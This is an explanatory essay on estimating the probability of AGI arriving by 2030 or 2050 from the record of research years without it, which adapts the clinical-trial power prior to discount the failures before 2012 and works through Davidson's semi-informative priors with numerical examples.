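# Power priors and the discounting of old evidence in AGI arrival forecasts

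## The forecasting problem and the evidence it starts from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that could do more or less any mental work a person can do. Artificial intelligence is usually said to have begun as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. Nobody built it in the 56 years from 1956 to 2011. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on data, became the dominant approach, and research has looked very different since. A forecaster in December 2026 who wants the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 or 2050 has to decide how much weight to give those early failures.

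A forecaster could give every year without AGI full weight, treating 1965 the same as 2025, or count only the years from 2012 on. Statisticians can also discount the older years, giving them some weight but less than recent ones. A standard tool for this is the power prior, which gives old data a weight between 0 and 1. It comes from medicine, and applying it to AGI takes some care because the AGI record contains no successes.

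### How repeated failure changes a forecast

Suppose a company drills for oil in an unexplored field. Its geologists think the field is either rich, with a 20% chance of oil at each well, or poor, with a 2% chance. They can't tell which, so they give the two even odds. Those odds are the prior, the belief they hold before seeing any results. They therefore put the chance of oil at the first well at 11%, the average of the two.

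Ten wells then come up dry. This would happen 10.7% of the time in a rich field (0.8 to the power of 10) and 81.7% of the time in a poor one (0.98 to the power of 10). These figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the observed results under each hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule, the geologists multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the two products so they add up to 1. The results are their posterior probabilities, 11.6% that the field is rich and 88.4% that it is poor. The chance of oil at the eleventh well is now 0.116 × 20% + 0.884 × 2%, or 4.1%.

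A hazard is the chance that something that has not happened yet will happen at the next attempt. Here the hazard dropped from 11% to 4.1% because the geologists' opinion of the field changed, though the field itself did not. If they had been nearly sure from the start that the field was poor, ten dry wells would hardly have changed their opinion, because they would have expected dry wells.

A forecast of AGI from past failures uses the same reasoning, with years of research in place of wells, except that the forecaster spreads belief over every possible success rate and the geologists considered only two. Each unit of effort that might have produced AGI is a trial. In the standard example, each calendar year is one trial and the forecast is made at the end of 2026. By then there have been 56 failures in the old era (1956–2011) and 15 in the new era (2012–2026). Counting from the end of 2026,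 there are 4 trials to the end of 2030 and 24 to the end of 2050.

### What the outside view leaves out

Forecasts like this take what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view. They start from how comparable efforts have gone and do not try to map the steps that remain. The fullest one for AGI is Davidson's 2021 *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson describes the forecasting problem with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation when AI research begins and from then on receives only annual figures on research inputs, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation, plus the fact that AGI does not exist yet. What probability should this person give to AGI arriving by some later year?

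The isolated forecaster does not know how good current systems are or how fast they are improving. Davidson conceded that some people consider this the most important evidence. He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to raise or lower on other grounds. In 2021 he thought it was too high for the next few years, because the best systems then were very far from AGI.

That correction probably now goes in the opposite direction. Forecasters who do look at the systems have moved their dates much earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reported that the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others, but surveys of AI researchers shifted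 in the same direction. Their median date for machines that can do most human professions moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The systems have also changed a good deal since 2021. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported marked gains in software engineering, operating computers and cybersecurity, where it was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's risk scale. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar games, earlier leading models had scored about 1%. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' set-up, writing new software libraries for itself partway through the games. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's set-up, which improved its memory, so a fair part of the result depends on the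 software around the model. Forrester also noted that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends, and that current models do not adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague would.

### What counts as success

The definition of AGI determines whether such a system qualifies and which years count as failures. The standard example uses Davidson's definition, which requires computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson explains in the full report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, that a collection of narrower systems working together would qualify. Plenty of ordinary office work requires remembering what happened last month and adjusting to it, so if Forrester is right about Astra's weaknesses, Astra does not qualify and 2026 counts as a failure.

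Many people would score it differently. Forrester declared AGI "here" under its own definition, which is software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra only just meets that definition, at the lowest of four stages. OpenAI introduced the model with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The company did not officially call it AGI, though its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thinks "we're there". Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a Comment for *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, according to Johnson. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same in September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Researchers at Google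 DeepMind, who grade systems by the share of people they can match, were more cautious before Astra came out. In the 2025 update of their paper, they held that AI had reached "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI, as Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?*.

Under the weaker definitions of AGI, it has already arrived, so a forecaster who accepts one of them has nothing left to forecast. The method uses a record of repeated failures to estimate the time until a first success.

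Stricter definitions of AGI cause a subtler problem. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discussed, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do most professions and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both targets have the same record so far, 71 years without a success, so the record can't explain the 69-year gap between them. The difference has to come from the prior. Davidson listed as a weakness of the method that small changes in the definition of AGI may not change the forecast, because the judgements behind the prior are too vague to reflect them.

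### Before and after 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label the contents of photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old by then, and this one was new mostly in its scale. It was trained in under a week on over a million labelled images, using two graphics processors of the kind sold for computer games. Much of the field switched to deep neural networks within a few years. According to Davidson's full report, spending on computation for the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Methods also improved. Davidson cited an OpenAI estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed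 level of performance on ImageNet fell 44-fold in seven years.

An attempt at AGI in 1975 was different in kind from one in 2025. By Davidson's figures, the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. If AGI takes a great deal of computation, most of the early efforts were bound to fail however easy or hard the remaining problem is, so those failures are very weak evidence about its difficulty. Similarly, the drillers would learn little from their early failures if their first rig had been too short to reach the oil.

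Forecasters still have a reason to keep the early years of AI research in their data. The Dartmouth researchers had the same goal as today's laboratories; their proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Their failure is evidence of how hard the task is. As Sarma and colleagues noted, the most visible early predictions badly underestimated perception and common sense, although a few prominent optimists made most of them and others at the time were more careful. Deep learning is also a promising method, and a forecaster who drops the early years loses the best evidence that capable researchers with such a method can be wrong for decades.

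### Discounting

In the drilling example, suppose the company drilled the first five of its ten dry wells with an old rig that may not have gone deep enough. If the geologists count all ten wells, the chance of oil at the next one is 4.1%. If they throw out the first five, it is 6.8%. If they compromise and count each of the first five as half a dry well, it is 5.2%. They have to choose the weight of one half from what they know about rigs, because the results so far don't determine it.

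Medical statisticians have made choices like this for decades, because patients are expensive to recruit and sometimes scarce. A company testing a new drug needs a control group, and reusing data from similar patients in earlier trials can make the new trial smaller. In children's medicine, where recruitment is difficult, reuse can decide whether the trial happens. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods, including the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the general idea and refers in its guidance to "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data". If the earlier patients differed in some way that matters, reusing their data without a discount can bias the result and make a useless drug look effective more often than the trial's error rate allows. A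 forecaster who counts 1956–2011 in full risks a similar bias if AI research before deep learning was a different enterprise.

No published AGI forecast appears to use a power prior by name, but forecasters have discounted old years in other ways, and Davidson used more than one. The simplest is a start date. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work, explained it as the time before which failure is no useful guide to later trials. This amounts to giving earlier years a weight of 0 and later years a weight of 1. Davidson mostly used 1956 but also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. Assuming a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year, the later start date raised the probability of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 8.9% to 12%.

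Davidson also tried partial weights for a start date much earlier than 1956. One could argue that people have wanted to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Counting from then would add nearly seven thousand failures to the record and cut the same forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%. Davidson thought this unreasonable because technology advanced so slowly in the ancient world that a year then should count for much less than a year now. Weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress reduced the seven thousand years to 168, 220 or 139 trials respectively, and gave a probability between 4% and 5%.

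Weighting years this way is effectively discounting, and it changed the result by a factor of about twenty. But Davidson applied these weights only to the years before 1956. When each trial is a calendar year and the count starts in 1956, every later year carries the same weight, so a failure in 1960 lowers the forecast as much as one in 2019.

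## Turning a record of failures into a probability

Davidson's model gives every year since 1956 the same weight because it builds on a rule that counts failures and ignores when they happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule for a deliberately artificial problem, in which someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far must estimate how likely it is to rise tomorrow. It has risen on 100% of past days, but a person who has seen only three sunrises shouldn't be certain of a fourth.

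Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance, p, of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If there have been s successes in t trials, Bayes' rule then gives a chance of (s + 1)/(t + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If all n trials so far have failed, the chance is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks with each failure but never reaches zero.

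### Laplace's rule applied to AGI

Davidson counted 64 years of failure between Dartmouth and the end of 2020. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 pass without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

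Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecaster who starts out far too hopeful is still too hopeful after 64 failures. The rule's answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

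In the forum discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson agreed with a defender of Laplace's rule that the optimism around Dartmouth was some reason to start with a high probability, but he still thought 50% was too high. He listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress. These milestones took more than 50 years on average, and the list left out the many projects that failed.

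### A more general model

Davidson kept Laplace's reasoning and let the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the forecaster's starting estimate of the chance of success, and the number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. The start year and the definition of a trial together determine how many failures count. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

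The starting belief about p is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The parameters work like counts of imaginary successes and failures, so a is v. For the mean to equal 1/N, b must be v(N − 1).

If each trial succeeds with chance p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the curve by this probability, as Bayes' rule requires, adds n to the exponent of (1 − p). The result is another beta distribution, with b larger by n and a mean of v/(vN + n). Dividing top and bottom by v gives the chance of success on the next trial after n failures:

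1/(N + n/v)

N stands for how hard the forecaster expected the task to be, and n/v for how much harder it looks after the failures.

A small v makes each failure count for more. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures lowers the estimate to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/600 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was much too large, because 50 failures are no great surprise to someone who gave each year a 1% chance. If v is 10, even 100 failures lower the estimate only to 1/110. He thought this drop was too small, since a fixed 1% chance would produce 100 straight failures only about 37% of the time. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1.

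Setting v to 1 also simplifies forecasts over several trials. The chance that the next trial fails is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and the chance that the one after it fails too is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Multiplying these fractions over m trials cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success within m trials:

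m/(N + n + m − 1)

For Davidson's forecast to 2036, n is 64 and m is 16. With N = 300 the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, and with N = 100 it gives 16/179, or 8.9%. Both match his published figures. Setting N = 2 gives 20%, the same as Laplace's rule.

The formula also makes N easier to interpret, because before any failures, the chance of success within N − 1 trials is exactly 50%. A forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gives even odds of AGI within 299 years of research. The distribution has a long tail, so the same forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI taking more than 1,200 years.

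The effect of the failures depends on N. Sixty-four failures cut Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/66, but they move an estimate of 1/300 only to 1/364. In 1956, a forecaster using Laplace's rule would have given 64 straight failures a probability of 1.5%. One who started at 1/300 would have given them 82%, and so would have had much less reason to revise the estimate afterward.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

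N describes what a forecaster believed before seeing the failures, so the forecaster can't derive it from them. Davidson looked for a value in four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 historical examples took a median of 75 years to develop. All of them were successes, so he tried to correct for the missing failures and conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort. The formula converts this to a first-trial probability of about 1/300, and a more optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years to 1/50. He thought anything below 1/3000 was too pessimistic, since it would give a serious field about a 3% chance or less of succeeding within a century.

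The remaining classes mostly gave him upper limits on the first-trial probability. If scientists are currently trying to build ten transformative technologies, a high first-trial probability for each would imply far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 breakthroughs in ten years and so derived a limit of 1/100, though he gave very little weight to the exact number. He also looked at technologies that transformed work and society. Assuming that history contains two of them, and that they are more likely in years of faster technological progress, he got a limit of 1/130. The problem with this class is that few developments, and possibly none, have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

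The best data came from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubted that solving a conjecture is much like developing AGI, and he rated this class the least informative of the four.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the classes, and said that if he had to pick a number it would be about 1/300, perhaps higher. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A difference that large changes the forecast substantially, because at low first-trial probabilities the forecast is almost proportional to 1/N. Going from 1/300 to 1/1000 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 1.5%.

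Hindsight may also have affected the range. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson admitted that knowing nobody had built AGI may have influenced his choice, making it too conservative. If so, the same failures lowered his forecast twice, through both N and n.

### Davidson's forecast in 2021

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort because a year in which a field doubles in size counts the same as a year in which it doesn't grow. Davidson therefore considered two other kinds of trial. He defined both as percentage increases because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take.

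In the version based on research effort, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. But AI was growing faster, with the number of papers rising by about 11% a year for two decades. At 11%, one calendar year counts as about 2.5 years of growth at the average rate, so 64 failures become roughly 159, and the 16 remaining trials become roughly 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The forecast rises because the extra remaining trials raise it by more than the extra failures lower it.

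In the version based on computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to grow from about $4.6 million, the cost of OpenAI's GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. The first-trial probability was harder to set. One of his methods assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. Another used the total computation done by animal nervous systems over evolution. He called such methods speculative. Four approaches gave a probability of AGI by 2036 between 11% and 22%, and he settled on 15%. Part of the increase came from giving half the weight to approaches that leave out nearly all the early failures.

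| Trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson weighted the three together, assigned some probability to AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or between 1% and 18% with more extreme inputs. Epoch AI gave the corresponding figures as about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

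These estimates date from 2021 and assume only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that the 8.0% would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. By his definition there wasn't, so the 4.6% now applies. Much of a fall like this comes from the shorter time left. In the calendar-year model with N = 300, five more failures change the chance of AGI by 2036 from 16/379 to 11/379, or from 4.2% to 2.9%. The numerator falls because 11 years remain instead of 16, while the denominator stays the same because each year that passes moves from m to n.

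Other forecasts rose over the same period. Sarma and colleagues reported that models based on computing trends now have central estimates in the 2030s, and that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. The calendar-year model could not have risen with them, because its only new evidence is another year of failure. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, has moved on to studying what happens as AI becomes very capable. His profile there, *Tom Davidson*, lists a 2026 article on whether a shortage of data would prevent an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress. According to its title, a shortage would only slow one down.

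### The standard example

The standard example extends the calculation to the end of 2026, with one virtual success and all 71 failures at full weight. It counts 1956 as a failure, which Davidson did not, but one extra failure makes almost no difference. With n = 71, the chance of AGI within m years is m/(N + 70 + m), where m is 4 for the end of 2030 and 24 for the end of 2050.

| First-trial probability | AGI in 2027 | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2050 |
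|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| 1/100 | 0.58% | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 5.3% | 25.0% |

At Davidson's preferred 1/300, AGI has about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. Using half a virtual success lowers these to 0.9% and 5.0%. Measuring trials by research effort, with the same 11% growth, raises them to about 2% and 11%.

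These probabilities are very low by current standards. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the standard example gives 1.9% for 2033, which is roughly the Metaculus median. With one virtual success and 71 failures at full weight, no first-trial probability can raise the forecast above about 5% for 2030 or 25% for 2050. A forecaster who finds those ceilings too low has to change another part of the model, such as how much the old failures count, or bring in evidence from outside it.

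### Objections to the inputs

In the comments on Epoch AI's guide, one reader argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson addresses this by choosing the probability and the length of a trial together. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of research. This requires N = 301 with yearly trials and N = 3,601 with monthly trials. In both cases, the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated at the end of 2020, is 4.2%.

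The figure of 1/300, then, is shorthand for a belief about a century or so of research, not a claim about what might have happened at Dartmouth in 1956. This answers the complaint about units of time, though the forecaster still has to decide when the century began and whether time is the right thing to measure.

Another objection is that the model leaves out evidence of progress. Davidson accepted that a prior like his is of little use when the omitted evidence is very good. For example, nobody needs a prior for the next iPhone's release date if Apple has already announced it. Evidence about AGI is nowhere near that good, but it is much better than it was in 2021, which weakens the case for relying on this model.

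Davidson's main tool for adding evidence about how close AGI is can only lower the forecast. A forecaster who thinks current systems are too weak for AGI to arrive within, for example, five years can count those years as failures in advance. Davidson gave no formula for evidence that AGI is closer than the model implies, but he advised forecasters to move towards expert surveys and more detailed models to the extent that they trust them.

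### Is research a series of trials?

The model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that a failure changes only the forecaster's opinion of that chance. Another comment on Epoch AI's guide called this "obvious nonsense". The commenter argued that attempts at any invention have practically no chance until its prerequisites are in place, and that success soon becomes almost inevitable after that.

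A second commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light-bulb filaments. His later tests had no better odds than his early ones, and he could have succeeded much sooner by trying cotton thread first. The critic answered that Edison was working late in the development of electric light. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on it for centuries without success. Humphry Davy made a short-lived incandescent light in the early 19th century, and the first patent for a bulb came about 40 years before Edison's.

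The critic is right, and I think most readers would agree. Constant odds of success make sense for a search through a box of filaments, but not for seventy years in which computation became a hundred billion times cheaper.

Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it has little effect on the forecast. He tested this with two more realistic models. In his conjunctive model, AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning, each with its own first-trial probability. For a fair comparison, he kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25%. With two achievements, each needs a first-trial probability of 1/100, which gives each a 50% chance within a century and the pair a 25% chance.

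AGI is very unlikely at first in this model, since both achievements would have to come early. The yearly chance then rises for some decades before falling. By 2020, though, the model gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, slightly higher than the simple model's 4.2%. With 100 achievements, the chance is 6.9%. In the standard example, two achievements give a 1.4% chance by 2030 and 7.9% by 2050, compared with 1.1% and 6.1% in the simple model.

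The sequential model also requires researchers to complete the steps in order, at most one per trial. It has no simple formula, so Davidson ran simulations. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays below that of the simple model for about 50 years and then overtakes it. After that, the two remain within a factor of about two.

The agreement depends on the forecaster having no opinion about how much work is left. If all anyone knows is that AGI is unfinished, only one step may remain. A forecaster who claims to know more can get a very different result. In one of Davidson's examples, each achievement starts with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is still missing after 64 years, 4% if two are missing, and 0.8% if three are missing. The agreement also depends on holding the 100-year probability fixed. Someone who thinks AGI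 needs too many steps to complete in a century will get a lower forecast. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident of that view but reasonable to give it some weight.

His reply therefore defends the overall probability fairly well, but it defends counting every year equally much less well. Suppose AGI requires ten independent achievements, each with the first-trial probability of 1/17 that Davidson used for that case. The chance of AGI in the first 20 years is then only 0.3%, compared with 6.3% in the simple model. A forecaster who believed this in 1956 would have been 99.7% sure that AGI would not arrive in the next two decades, and so would have learned almost nothing when it didn't, yet the simple formula counts those 20 failures in full.

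## Weighting old failures with a power prior

The power prior keeps Davidson's model but counts each old failure as a fraction of a failure. A forecaster who expected almost nothing from the first twenty years of AI research can then give the failures from those years very little weight.

### The definition

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, had in mind a new medical study whose analysts also have data from an earlier, similar one. They defined the power prior as

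π(θ | D0, a0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ | c0)

Here θ (theta) is the unknown quantity, such as the share of patients who recover on a drug, and D0 is the old data. L(θ | D0) is the likelihood of the old data for each possible value of θ. The initial prior, π0, is the belief about θ before anyone has seen the old data, and c0 is the settings that determine it. In the AGI model, θ is p, the chance of success in one trial, and c0 consists of N and v. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right-hand side gives the shape of the curve, and dividing by a constant makes the total probability 1. Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst who fixes a0 in advance can ignore that constant.

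The exponent a0 is the discount weight. When it is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule and gives what an analyst would believe after the old study. When it is 0, the likelihood is 1 for every value of θ, so the initial prior is unchanged. Values in between flatten the likelihood, which spreads belief over a wider range of θ. The new data then enter at full weight. A weight above 1 would make an old patient count for more than a new one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which uses the cancer trial E1684 as old data for a later trial, E1690, excludes such weights because they generally make no sense.

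The weight given to old data can change a study's conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 183 usable patients, using an earlier trial of 823 as the old data. They treated the weight as uncertain and varied their prior expectation of it. When its average came out at 0.02, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57 on the log-odds scale, so the drug might have done nothing. When the average came out at 0.53, the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. They advised analysts to try several weights, both small and large, and never to rely on one.

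The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls a fixed weight "static discounting", because the analysis borrows the same amount from the old data whatever the new trial shows. Its example is a drug that already works in adults. If analysts carried the adult results over to a children's trial at full weight, those results alone would usually be enough to declare success, and they would often outweigh the children's results. The AGI record is similarly lopsided, with 56 old failures and 15 new ones.

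### A clinical example

Suppose 20 of 100 patients on a standard treatment recovered in an old trial, and 12 of 30 recovered on the same treatment in a new one. The analysts start with a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, which makes every recovery rate equally likely.

The likelihood of the old data is proportional to p^20 × (1 − p)^80. Raising it to the power 0.5 halves both exponents and gives p^10 × (1 − p)^40, the likelihood of 10 recoveries among 50 patients. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for binary outcomes, which is to multiply the old successes and failures by a0 and add the results to the two parameters of the initial prior.

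| Discount weight | Old trial counts as | Estimate before the new trial | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 10 of 50 recovered | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 100 recovered | 20.6% | 25.0% |

Halving the weight hardly changes the estimate before the new trial, because 10 out of 50 is the same proportion as 20 out of 100. But it makes the analysts less sure of the estimate, raising its standard deviation from 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points, so the new patients' results change it more. At a weight of 0, the estimate depends almost entirely on the new trial.

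### Fifty-six failures at half weight

The old AGI record is simpler because it contains no successes. The likelihood of 56 failures is (1 − p)^56. Raising this to the power a0 gives (1 − p)^(56 × a0), the likelihood of 56 × a0 failures. Adding the 15 new failures at full weight gives the number of effective failures, 56 × a0 + 15. It need not be a whole number, since the beta distribution accepts fractions. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within m years becomes

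m/(N + 56 × a0 + 15 + m − 1)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a weight of 0.5, the 56 old failures count as 28, which brings the total to 43 effective failures. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/343, or 0.29%. The chance by the end of 2030 (m = 4) is 4/(300 + 43 + 3) = 4/346, or 1.2%. By the end of 2050 (m = 24), it is 24/366, or 6.6%.

At full weight these figures were 1.1% and 6.1%. Discarding half of the old record raises the chance for 2050 by only half a percentage point because the initial prior is already strong. Bennett and colleagues measure a prior's strength by its effective sample size, the number of observations it is worth, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the sum of the two beta parameters. With one virtual success, the initial prior is worth N observations, or 300 here. The old failures add 56 at full weight and 28 at half weight, so most of the pessimism in the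 forecast comes from the initial prior.

Discounting old failures raises the forecast more when the first-trial probability is higher. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, giving old failures half weight raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 12.4% to 14.5%. Under Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, it raises the chance from 25% to 35%.

### What half a failure means

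Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, without first raising the likelihood to a power. A critic could fairly call the exponent ad hoc, a way to discount inconvenient data. AI researchers either built AGI in 1960 or did not, so it is odd to count that year as half a failure.

When the record contains only failures, a0 can be read as the ratio of the old-era arrival rate to the new-era rate. Suppose AGI would arrive at a steady rate λ (lambda) during a new-era year. The chance of getting through the year without it is then e^(−λ), which the model calls 1 − p. If the rate in an old-era year was only a0 times as high, the chance of getting through that year without AGI is e^(−a0 × λ), which equals (1 − p)^a0. Over 56 such years the chance is (1 − p)^(56 × a0), which is the discounted likelihood.

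A forecaster who gives the old failures half weight is doing ordinary Bayesian updating and assuming that an old year had half the hazard of a new one. If a new-era year has a 1% chance of success, an old-era year had about a 0.5% chance. Each old failure still counts as one whole failure, but it is weaker evidence because failure was more likely in an old year. Similarly, a dry well is weaker evidence that there is no oil if the drill was short.

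The forecaster at the end of the previous section thinks AGI needs ten independent achievements and, in 1956, gave it a 0.3% chance within 20 years. A weight of 0.05 on each of those years reproduces this forecast, because the 20 years then count as one trial, and the first trial has a 1/300 (0.3%) chance of success.

Davidson reasoned the same way when he counted the seven thousand years before 1956 as one or two hundred trials. He never raised a likelihood to a power, but the arithmetic is the same as giving those years an average discount weight of 0.02 to 0.03.

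His weights also varied from year to year, as a power prior's can. When every year is a failure, the forecast depends only on the sum of the weights. Giving all 56 old years half weight yields 28 effective failures, as does raising the weight steadily from 0 in 1956 to 1 in 2011, or ignoring the years before 1984 and counting the rest in full. A forecaster who dislikes fractional failures can therefore get the same forecast by picking a start date.

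This equivalence holds only for records without successes. Reznik (2026) proved in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* that, in general, discounting a whole dataset predicts better on average than giving full weight to a smaller part of it with the same effective size. For example, 50 patients chosen from 100 may include too many who recovered, and giving all 100 half weight reduces that risk. All 56 old AGI years were failures, so it makes no difference which 28 the forecaster chooses.

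The relative-hazard reading assumes that the ratio between the two eras' hazards is the same however hard AGI turns out to be, and this is doubtful. A forecaster might start with two theories, each given a 50% probability. On the fast theory, every new-era year has a 5% chance of producing AGI, and on the slow theory it has a 0.5% chance. If old years had half the hazard under both theories, the 56 old failures would cut the probability of the fast theory from 50% to 21%. But under the fast theory, AGI might be easy once computation is cheap enough and impossible before then. Old years would then have had no chance of producing AGI under the fast theory and a small chance under the slow theory, so the same 56 failures would raise the probability of the fast theory to 54%.

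Many people who expect AGI soon hold something like this second version of the fast theory. They see the old failures as, if anything, very slight evidence for an early arrival. No single discount weight between 0 and 1 can represent that view, because a fixed weight only changes how much the failures count against success. A weight of 0 comes closest, since it ignores the failures entirely.

### When the old data contain successes

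The hazard interpretation fails in the clinical example. At half weight, the old trial's 20 recoveries among 100 patients became 10 among 50, which still implied a recovery rate of 20%. If the old patients had faced half the hazard of recovery that new patients face, the data would imply a new rate of about 36%, since 1 − 0.64^0.5 is 0.2. Successes under worse conditions are a reason to expect a higher success rate under better ones, but the power prior doesn't account for this because it shrinks successes and failures by the same factor.

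Medical statisticians usually discount an old trial because they doubt its relevance, without knowing whether its patients were more or less likely to recover than today's. Half weight expresses this doubt because it keeps the old estimate but gives it less influence. When the record contains only failures, doubting its relevance and assuming a lower hazard in the past happen to give the same formula, because half of zero successes is still zero. The formulas differ if an AGI forecaster widens the record to include other technologies, some of which people did build. The forecaster would then have to decide which of the two assumptions the weight represents.

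A more general defence of the power prior also covers successes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of a distribution g from a distribution h is the average of log(g/h) over values drawn from g, and it is zero only when g and h are the same.

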